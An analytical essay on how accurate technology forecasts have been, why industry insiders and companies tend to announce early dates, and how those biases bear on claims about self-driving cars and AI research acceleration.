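### Which forecasters and methods did better

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts, including the technology's maturity and the type of publication, and found that only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters who extended measured trends did better than those who relied on opinion. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises a larger 2012 study by the same group, with 1,055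 verified forecasts, and reports that experts were better at predicting whether something would happen, while people using numerical trends were better at predicting when.

In the 2018 data, Mullins found that 48 percent of forecasts from numerical trends succeeded, against 16 percent of those from expert panels. The experts were also worse at predicting whether events would happen at all. Only 19 of the 58 events they forecast had happened, compared with 52 of the 78 forecast from trends.

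Even that comparison is weak, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts Mullins checked came from a single 1964 RAND report. Some were worded so loosely that they seemed to describe things that already existed. One was for a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates from 20 percent for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68 percent for a NASA report on space. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of who wrote each report.

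Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, but the test doesn't support this for the expert panels. They scored 17 percent, while a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time under the study's assumptions. The test failed to show that the panels were worse than chance, which is not evidence that they were better.

The trends that did well in the scored studies were series of numbers, such as cost or output, that the forecaster could check. Forecasters can also talk about trends without measuring them. Luu, who scored individual futurists, gave the physicist and popular author Michio Kaku 3 percent and noted his reliance on exponential progress in computing, biotechnology and anything "quantum".

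### Vague statements, judges and missing technologies

All of these results depend on researchers being able to interpret old forecasts. The 1964 RAND report forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks how accurate forecasts would have to be to count as reliable, since the report gave no threshold. Researchers usually drop the vaguest statements. This makes the remaining scores more trustworthy, but the accuracy rates describe only forecasters who were precise enough to check.

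Judges also have a lot of discretion. Albright's panellists differed greatly in how many of the 100 innovations they thought had arrived. When Kott and Perconti's judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the judges they considered most knowledgeable. A mechanical rule reduces this discretion but can produce odd results. A 1978 report forecast that 55.2 percent of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990, and the actual figure was 58.5 percent. Mullins's team marked the forecast as a failure because the share had reached 55 percent in 1985, just too early to fall within the 30 percent window.

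Few old forecasts came with a probability, so a scorer can't tell a confident miss from a hedged one. Newer exercises such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ask for probabilities. There is also usually no baseline, so a forecaster who predicts only the obvious will get a high score. Muehlhauser found no large study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided these problems. He advised readers not to draw major conclusions even from Mullins's study, which he had commissioned.

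The studies also omit technologies that nobody forecast. A forecaster who lists ten inventions scores 100 percent if all ten arrive, even if the list lacks the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti regard this as perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because an army that fails to foresee an enemy's weapon is in as much trouble as one that prepares for a weapon that never comes.

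### Base rates to carry forward

A forecaster can still take some rough starting figures from this work, provided that each figure stays attached to the question it answers.

| Question | Base rate | From |
|---|---|---|
| Will the event come within 30 percent of the forecast period, up to ten years ahead? | 38 to 39 percent | Fye and colleagues |
| The same, more than about ten years ahead | 14 to 37 percent | Fye and colleagues; Mullins |
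| Will a technology exist by a date 20 to 33 years ahead? | 45 to 76 percent | Albright; Kott and Perconti |
| The same, for information technologies | 80 to 87 percent | Albright; Kott and Perconti |
| The same, for physical technologies | Under 50 to 65 percent | Albright; Kott and Perconti |

The best supported of these findings is that forecasts about information technologies were more accurate, because it appears in two sets of forecasts made about 30 years apart and scored by different judges. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. But the figures of 80 to 87 percent cover only whether the technology existed, so they shouldn't raise anyone's confidence that an AI product will be on sale, or in wide use, by a particular date.

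None of the teams reported separate rates for people with a financial stake in what they forecast, so the table has no row for company announcements. The closest substitute is the set of fourteen self-driving forecasts, all of which looked ten years ahead or less. Only two or three of them (14 to 21 percent) had a slip ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, which is about half the rate that Fye's team found at that distance, or less. If the true rate for such forecasts were 38 percent, a set of fourteen would do this badly by chance 5 to 16 percent of the time. Because of this, and because these forecasts were famous ones, the shortfall is only weak evidence that companies do worse than other forecasters.

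## Whether insiders agree because they know or because they think alike

When most of the people building a technology predict similar dates for it, they may know something outsiders don't, or they may share a mistake. We can't tell which from the studies that scored old forecasts, but other evidence can help, and some of it favours the insiders.

### What insiders know

Insiders see results before anyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, then sent a small team to check. Over 11 weeks the team reviewed internal data, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its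 models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. AP (2026) says the comparison is with the pace a year earlier.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so anyone working only from published material would have lacked most of it. Sarma and colleagues also think that AI laboratories are best placed to track how much AI speeds up AI research, and that outsiders guessing from indirect signs would be far less reliable.

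Insiders also know which problems are still unsolved. In 2016 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project and knew what its cars still couldn't do, was far more cautious than Lyft's John Zimmer, whose company arranged rides with human drivers. Both worked in the industry, but Urmson was much closer to the engineering.

Finally, insiders can act on their own forecasts. A company can hire people and move money to meet a date, so its forecast is partly a plan. The planners of the Human Genome Project set and controlled its schedule, and the project finished early. But a company can also end its own project, as Ford and GM did.

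### How insiders come to share a mistake

People who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to go and work on it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 engineers expect driverless cars within ten years and 700 don't. If half the believers and a tenth of the doubters join the industry, it will have 150 believers and 70 doubters. About 68 percent of insiders will then expect the cars within ten years, against 30 percent of all the engineers, although nobody has learned anything about cars. If half the doubters later leave, the figure rises to 81 percent, and a survey of the industry will seem to show growing confidence. Some of the doubters who stay may also keep quiet, especially if their pay or their employer's fundraising depends on the ten-year forecast.

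Insiders also share evidence, because they read the same papers and watch the same demonstrations. Hundreds of engineers could draw conclusions from the cars that finished DARPA's 2007 course, but the event was only one piece of evidence. If it made them too hopeful, they were all wrong in the same direction.

People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has usually run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the "planning fallacy" in 1979. They blamed the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of one's own plan rather than from the record of similar projects. Kahneman later described being on a team that was writing a school textbook. The members separately wrote down how long they thought it would take, and every estimate was between 18 and 30 months. One of them then recalled that about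 40 percent of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The members had agreed because they were all reasoning from the same plan.

For a 1994 paper testing the planning fallacy, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their final-year theses. On average the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days, a slip ratio of about 1.6, and only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted.

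In another of the paper's experiments, the optimism disappeared when the researchers had people connect their past record to the current task. Outsiders, who predicted how long someone else would take, made more use of that person's past record but overestimated the time. Taking the outside view can therefore overcorrect, which matters for AI, where many recent forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

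Bad forecasts can come from self-interest as well as honest optimism. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes transport projects, especially railways, whose estimated ratios of benefits to costs were often wrong by severalfold. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues tested political and economic explanations for these errors as well as psychological ones, since planners who want a project approved have a motive to make it look good.

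### Whether the most expert people lean early

Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared experts with one another, using a 1993 German technology survey and a 1998 Austrian one. Both were Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Tichy found that experts who rated their own knowledge higher were more optimistic. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or government.

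Tichy thinks top experts are more optimistic because they are personally involved and underestimate the problems of making an innovation work and getting people to use it. If so, their forecasts of deployment and adoption need more correction than their forecasts of capability. But both surveys looked many years ahead, so most of the outcomes were still unknown in 2002, and "optimistic" largely meant more optimistic than other respondents. The less expert respondents may have been too pessimistic, like Buehler's observers. Tichy suggests panels that mix levels of expertise and types of employer, rather than ignoring top experts.

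McKinsey's surveys of the self-driving industry show how insiders' forecasts changed over time. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* surveyed 75 executives in 2021. McKinsey repeated the survey in 2023 for *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* and in 2025 for *Where to next?*.

| Survey | Robotaxis at large scale | Driverless trucks | Average change since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2026 or later | 2026 or later | |
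| 2023 | 2030 | 2028 to 2031 | Two to three years later |
| 2025 | 2030 | 2032 | One to two years later |

Over four years, the expected dates moved back by three to five years on average. The 2021 group expected large-scale robotaxis to be at least five years away, and the 2025 forecast was still five years. The 2021 group also expected the first private cars with Level 4 self-driving on highways by 2024 or 2025, but no company had a Level 4 car on general sale by December 2026.

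A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should revise a date earlier about as often as later, because any predictable revision should already be in the forecast. Two revisions in the same direction could be bad luck, but these came after years of similar delays in the industry, which the executives could have allowed for. The robotaxi date does seem to be settling. McKinsey's 2025 article says it moved by one year, from 2029 to 2030, but the 2023 article had already given 2030.

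In both 2021 and 2023, about 60 percent of the executives named regulation as the biggest bottleneck, although rare driving situations probably explain more of the delay. Buehler and his colleagues found that people who had missed their own deadlines similarly blamed outside, temporary causes. The share of executives who blamed the technology did rise, from 26 percent in 2021 to 32 percent in 2023. In 2021, respondents from start-ups expected earlier dates than respondents from traditional companies, as one would expect if believers are more likely to join start-ups.

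### Whether insiders know what other insiders think

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely it was that someone would create a computer system with subjective experience by 2040. They also asked the experts to guess the median answer in their own field. The question concerns consciousness rather than AI capabilities, but it shows how well specialists can predict one another's views.

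| Group | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds research | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 33.2% | 35% |
| Forecasting | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% |

The 18 AI research and policy experts guessed their own group's median 18 points too low, a gap that would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time. The forecasters guessed 15 points too high, but there were only seven of them. Four of the five groups guessed between 30 and 34 percent, although their actual medians ran from 15 to 50. They may have been guessing what people in general think, with little knowledge of their own group's views.

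The AI experts don't seem to have copied what they took to be the consensus, since their median probability was 50 percent and they expected their peers to say about 32 percent. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may keep people who expect early dates from saying so. They also point out that people who expect digital minds soon may have been more likely to take the survey, and that participants may not have allowed for this. Either way, an insider's claim that everyone in the field agrees may be wrong.

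### Whether insiders can judge their own progress

Insiders can also be wrong about how their own work is going. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The economists and machine-learning experts METR asked for forecasts predicted even larger cuts, of 39 and 38 percent.

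The first trial is out of date because programmers now use much better tools. In February METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial were about 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new ones were about 4 percent faster. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 25 percent for the developer who gained most.

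METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. The data therefore underrepresented enthusiasts, the opposite of what happens when doubters leave an industry.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. AI makes some minor tasks so quick that people do more of them, which raises speed more than value. Respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when experienced programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI.

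METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, probably because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

By autumn 2026, METR had tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI. The programmers in the early 2025 trial were wrong about how much AI was helping them, but right about where it was heading. An insider's impression of current gains still needs a measurement to back it up, but the 2025 trial is no longer a good reason to dismiss such impressions.

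### How many independent opinions there are

When insiders share evidence and assumptions, twenty of them are worth far fewer than twenty independent forecasters. The number can be calculated. Suppose there are n experts, all equally accurate, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each expert's error has variance σ², the error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives:

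effective number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 experts with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. Adding more of them hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r, which here is 2. One equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.9 if the outsider's forecast got about a third of the weight.

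The formula also shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose all 20 experts share an error with a standard deviation of three years, and each also has a personal error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variance is shared, so r is 0.5. Their dates will scatter by about three years around their average. A reader who treats the experts as independent will calculate the average's uncertainty as 3 ÷ √20, or about 0.7 years. The true figure is about 3.1 years, because the shared error doesn't show up in the scatter.

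Nobody has measured r, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for AI insiders. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This disagreement shows that their individual errors are large, but the error they share could be large too. Estimating r requires a record of past forecasts, which would show whether the forecasters' errors tended to go in the same direction.

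### Checks on an insider consensus

One check is to look at forecasts by people who have left their companies. Between 2021 and 2023 some self-driving companies closed or cut back, and their executives were less likely to be in McKinsey's next survey. The expected dates moved later even without them, so the industry's original forecasts may have been even further off than the surveys suggest. Urmson's 2019 forecast, made after leaving Google, was right. But Urmson had become cautious while still there, and then founded a competitor, so leaving a company doesn't make someone an outsider. People may also leave because they think a technology is coming too fast.

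Another check is to compare what insiders say in public with what they say in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) does this for Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was firmer than the private one and leaned towards slower progress. Anthropic may have had a reason to prefer a low number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk, although METR agreed that the risk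 of catastrophe was low.

Private staff surveys help only if they are well designed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The problems included the number of people surveyed and how the questions were framed. METR suggests asking about the value of work instead of its speed, and surveying managers as well as the people doing the work.

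The best check is whether people without a stake agree after seeing the same data. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic, but its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories. METR isn't a complete outsider, because AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access to their models and tokens to use them with, as it acknowledges on its website. But it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence, so its agreement counts for more than that of another Anthropic employee.

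This check may become less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report on publicly available models, concludes that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

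## What the forecaster gains from naming an early date

A forecaster may have a sound idea of when a technology will arrive and still announce an earlier date, because the announcement brings in money, customers or staff long before anyone can check it. Insiders can also share a mistake that no one profits from.

### What an early date brings in

An early date can help a company raise capital. On 22 April 2019 Elon Musk forecast a million robotaxis for the following year. Ten days later Tesla began selling new shares and bonds, which raised about $2.7 billion. CNBC reported that Musk had told investors on a call that self-driving would make Tesla a $500 billion company. Investors had other reasons to buy, so the timing doesn't prove that they bought because of the forecast. Tesla reached that value in November 2020 without having any robotaxis.

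Naming an early date can also lift a share price. GM was planning to launch robotaxis in 2019 when SoftBank's Vision Fund, a technology investor, agreed in May 2018 to put $2.25 billion into GM's subsidiary Cruise. GM's shares rose about 13 percent that day. SoftBank paid $900 million at first and held back the other $1.35 billion until Cruise's cars were ready for commercial service. GM missed its 2019 date, but in 2022 it bought out SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion. An investor can therefore profit even if the forecast fails, as long as someone later buys the stake for more than the investor paid.

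In October 2016 Tesla began charging buyers $3,000 in advance for a "Full Self-Driving" package, on top of $5,000 for its existing driver-assistance features. Most early buyers waited until 2022 for software that would steer on city streets, and even then they had to supervise it. By then the price had reached $15,000. Buyers had much more reason to pay in 2016 if they expected the car to drive itself within a year or two than if they expected to wait ten years.

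Recruitment is harder to document, because companies rarely admit that their forecasts are meant to attract job applicants, but Musk did. Announcing a Tesla event on AI in July 2021, he wrote that its "purpose is recruiting". At the event he presented a humanoid robot, played by a dancer in a costume, and said a prototype would probably exist the following year. A prototype walked on stage in September 2022, as he had forecast. A motive for naming an early date is a reason to check the date, but it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

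Early announcements can also discourage rivals. In 1964 IBM announced a computer to compete with the fastest machine then on sale, made by the much smaller Control Data. IBM didn't deliver one until 1967. Control Data sued, alleging that IBM had sold "paper machines and phantom computers" to make customers wait. IBM settled in 1973, partly by selling Control Data a valuable subsidiary at a low price.

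Pay is a more complicated incentive. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give Musk shares worth about $1 trillion over ten years. One of its targets is a million robotaxis in commercial operation, the number he had forecast for 2020. That target rewards deploying robotaxis rather than promising them. But Musk earns each block of shares only if Tesla also reaches a target market value, starting at $2 trillion, and market value depends on what investors expect. The award also suggests that the original date deserved little trust, since Tesla's board gave Musk until 2035 to do what he had said would take about a year.

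### What a missed date costs

US law protects most forecasts by companies whose shares already trade publicly. Under the "safe harbour" in a 1995 law, investors can't win damages over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Courts also dismiss claims about "puffery", talk too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, so the vagueness that makes a forecast impossible to score also makes it legally safer.

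Tesla has tested these rules repeatedly. In 2017 it said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, but it didn't reach that rate until mid-2018. Investors sued and lost. In a 2021 appeal ruling, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the safe harbour covers such production targets if the company attaches cautionary language, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk.

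A second group of investors sued over what Tesla and Musk had said about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A federal judge dismissed the case on 30 September 2024, finding that most of the statements fell under the safe harbour, were too general to sue over, or were not false when made (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed*, 2024). The investors pointed out that Musk had sold about $39.4 billion of Tesla shares in the period. The judge held that his profit of nearly $34 billion didn't show that he was cashing out at other shareholders' expense (Insurance Journal, 2024).

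The investors appealed and lost again. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered eight of Musk's statements about when full autonomy would arrive and classed at least four as "clearly opinions". An opinion can mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, but the investors had not shown that Musk "did not honestly believe" his timeline. The judges gave weight to Tesla's repeated warnings that the work might take longer than planned. They also accepted that Musk had sold his shares after the bad news came out, and may have needed the cash to buy Twitter. The ruling does not set a precedent. In January 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

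In these rulings, the judges decided that the investors had not made a good enough case that Musk lied. They did not decide that his dates were reasonable, and a sincere forecast can still be a terrible one. According to the judgment, Tesla had told California's regulators that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", which suggests how he arrived at his dates. Anyone who hears a forecast like that can ask the forecaster what the rates are.

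False statements about the present are much riskier than missed forecasts. In 2022 a jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, of fraud, partly for claiming that the company had a working truck. The truck in its promotional video was just rolling down a hill. Milton was sentenced to four years in prison, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025. If he had only promised a working truck by some date and missed it, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

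A company that misses its forecast dates can be sued. Tesla faces a class action by people who bought its cars, and in March 2026 it was trying to have the class thrown out on the grounds that buyers may never have seen its statements about self-driving (Mealey's, *Tesla Says Certified Class Did Not Prove Members Saw 'Self-Driving' Claim*, 2026). *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026) reports that Tesla was also fighting another investor suit, which it called "nearly identical" to the one it had won. Both cases came years after the forecasts, and a forecaster who needs money this year may not give that risk much weight.

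The safe harbour doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so it didn't protect Anthropic's share prospectus. Interviews that executives gave while a company was private carry little legal risk because few outsiders owned shares and could sue.

### Honest optimism or deliberate misstatement

The best evidence on how incentives affect forecasts comes from construction. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. Costs ran over in almost nine out of ten. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years.

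Flyvbjerg later collected data on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that 8.5 percent finished on time and on budget, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. Average cost overruns were 120 percent for nuclear power stations and 1 percent for solar farms, which fits the earlier comparison of nuclear and solar forecasts. The average for computing projects was 73 percent, but a typical software project is not very late or over budget. Almost all of the average came from the worst 18 percent of projects, which overran by an average of 447 percent.

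Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, the honest error behind the planning fallacy, from strategic misrepresentation, in which forecasters understate costs on purpose to get a project approved. The 2002 paper favours the second explanation and uses the word "lying". Its main argument is that honest mistakes should go in both directions, or at least shrink as planners learn, and the errors in cost estimates did neither. Interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, also support this explanation, since some transport forecasters admitted to him that they had adjusted their numbers to suit their superiors.

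A third possible explanation is selection, which requires neither dishonesty nor optimism. Suppose five projects would each cost $100 million, and honest planners estimate $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. If a ministry approves the two with the lowest estimates, those two will overrun by 18 percent on average, even though the five estimates were right on average. News coverage selects technology forecasts in a similar way, because the earliest date makes the best headline. This must be part of the reason, perhaps a large part, that technologies arrive later than famous forecasts predicted.

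The remedy depends on whether a planner is honestly too optimistic or is deliberately skewing the numbers. An honest planner will probably improve if shown the record of similar projects, but one who is skewing the numbers will find a reason why the record doesn't apply, and needs a penalty for being wrong. Readers of corporate forecasts usually can't tell which kind of planner made them and can't impose penalties, so the practical course is to correct the date in both cases.

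Optimism can help stock analysts' careers even though their accuracy is easy to measure. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers also did better, which gave analysts a reason to be optimistic without being told to. When an analyst's employer had helped sell the shares of a company the analyst covered, accuracy mattered less for the analyst's career and optimism mattered more.

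### Choosing the date to announce

A simple model shows how far incentives alone can move an announced date. Suppose a forecaster's honest belief about when a product will be ready is lognormal, which is a bell curve on a scale where doubling and halving are equal steps. The median is 8 years and the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.8. If the announced date turns out too early, the company loses some reputation for each year it is late. If the date turns out too late, the company has scared off investors and recruits, and the loss per year is four times as large.

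Consider moving the announced date back by a day. If the product arrives before that date, the extra day costs 4 units. If it arrives after, the extra day saves 1. Let p be the forecaster's own probability that the product arrives by the announced date. The best date is where the two balance:

4p = 1 − p, so p = 1 ÷ 5 = 20 percent

The forecaster should announce the 20th percentile of the belief, which is 8 × e^(0.8 × −0.84), or about 4 years. The forecaster then expects to miss that date four times out of five. If the belief is sound, the median slip ratio of such announcements will be 8 ÷ 4, or about 2, even though the forecaster has made no error of judgment.

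The median ratio for the self-driving forecasts is also roughly 2, but the match is weak evidence for the model. Other costs and spreads give the same ratio, and so would honest optimism with no incentive to name an early date.

If naming a date that is too late hurts the forecaster k times as much per year of error as naming one that is too early, the best date to announce is the percentile 1 ÷ (1 + k) of the forecaster's private forecast. A reader can use this formula in reverse to estimate the forecaster's private median from the announced date. The table does this for an announcement of "four years" and a spread of 0.8.

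| Cost ratio k | Percentile announced | Private median behind "four years" |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 80th | 2.0 years |
| 1 | 50th | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 33rd | 5.6 years |
| 4 | 20th | 7.8 years |
| 9 | 10th | 11.2 years |

The answer depends heavily on k, which nobody publishes, and also on the spread. With k at 4, a spread of 0.4 gives 5.6 years and a spread of 1.2 gives 11. A reader can estimate k from a forecaster's record, because a forecaster with a sound belief will meet a share 1 ÷ (1 + k) of the announced dates. Only two of the fourteen famous self-driving forecasts came true on time, which implies a k of about 6. The same record would also fit forecasters with bad judgment and no incentive to name early dates, but which explanation is right makes little difference when correcting the next date from the same source.

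Once audiences learn to double every date, a forecaster who wants them to expect a technology in eight years has to say four, and one who honestly says eight will leave them expecting it in sixteen. Careful forecasters then have a reason to exaggerate or keep quiet. This is a reason to correct each source by its own record instead of applying one discount to a whole industry.

### Who gains from a late date

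The forecaster in the table's first row loses more from naming a date too early than from naming one too late. With the same honest median of 8 years, this forecaster would announce almost 16 years.

Incumbents often have an incentive to say that a new technology will come late, or a stronger one to say that it will never come. In April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, Steve Ballmer, the head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of it getting any significant market share. Microsoft sold software for rival phones. Ballmer may well have believed what he said, but he also had a commercial reason not to tell his customers that the iPhone would succeed.

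Companies that want to avoid regulation have a reason to describe a technology as far off or impractical. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90 percent within about five years. In 1972 GM warned that having to fit catalytic converters to all its 1975 cars might halt production, but it fitted them to most of those cars and kept producing. The industry was too pessimistic about what it could do by 1975, though the law's date was also too early, since new cars didn't meet the full 90 percent cuts until the early 1980s.

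Critics can become attached to a position too. Someone known for doubting a technology loses face by conceding that it has arrived, and gains attention from each new doubt. In a 1995 column, Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet network, predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996. It didn't, and at a conference in 1997 he put a copy of the column in a blender with some water and drank it. This probably did his reputation no harm, which suggests that wrong dismissals damage a forecaster about as little as wrong promises do. People who warn that a technology is dangerous have the opposite incentive, to name an early date, because a warning about the next three years gets more attention than one about the next thirty.

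To please investors, a company may name early dates for products that are far off but prefer modest targets for its next profits. Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki (2004) found that analysts' earnings forecasts tend to start the year too high and end it slightly too low, especially when managers are about to sell shares.

### What spending shows

A common reply is that companies are backing their forecasts with enormous sums, and spending is harder to fake than words. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a signal of "high" robustness and specific timeline predictions as "low". In early 2026 they put annual spending on AI infrastructure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense knowledge and the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade.

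According to the paper's own note, its robustness rating measures whether a signal is consistent and independent, not whether it predicts dates accurately. Capital investment shows that the industry believes in near-term progress, but not that the belief is true. Calling this signal independent also seems generous, since the biggest spenders are often the ones naming the earliest dates.

A company's spending may not show how confident it is. Suppose a company can spend $10 billion for a chance at a business worth $200 billion. The bet pays on average if the chance of success is above 5 percent, so the company might sensibly spend the money while thinking it will probably fail. Sarma and colleagues add that a firm may invest to keep a competitor from getting there first, and that a few very rich companies may have nowhere better to put their cash. A company could have either reason without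 believing in any particular date.

Spending shows that a company isn't only talking, and it gives a little evidence about timing. Companies typically expect to use their AI servers for five or six years, so buying them makes sense only if the servers will earn money within that time. But the servers could earn it by running today's kind of AI for more customers, so heavy spending on them is better evidence of expected demand than of an expected breakthrough.

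### Filings, technical reports and interviews

A company may describe the same facts differently to different readers. In October 2026 Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on its new AI model. The report's first finding on AI research is that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and its second is that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

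On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress and faster release schedule. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), the Arabic edition of the interview, also reports that he called leadership in AI the company's top priority.

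A reader who saw only the interview would probably expect much faster progress from DeepMind than one who saw only the safety report, but both accounts may be true. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives figures from the safety report that support each. AI writes more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, and the share of code changes with about that level of AI involvement rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. Yet about 88 percent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Automation on this scale could be a major factor in progress without speeding it up, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, laboratories may need more automation just to maintain their current pace as each improvement gets harder to find.

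The timing may also matter, because the report's figures stop in September and three of the four models came out after that. A faster release schedule doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can split one advance into four products. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu also didn't claim the process runs without people.

Google had an incentive to slant both the safety report and the interview. The report assesses the speed of Google's AI research in its chapter on loss of control, and the company's safety rules call for stronger precautions if AI speeds up that research enough, so a finding of no significant acceleration is convenient. In an interview, a company that plans to spend about $205 billion on infrastructure in a year benefits from the impression that the money is producing rapid gains. Because these incentives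 push in opposite directions, the truth is quite likely somewhere between the two accounts.

Evidence from outside a company would help more than a closer reading of its own claims. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds this consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Mowshowitz also points out that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which shows how much a date can depend on whether a company reports a twofold speedup or none.

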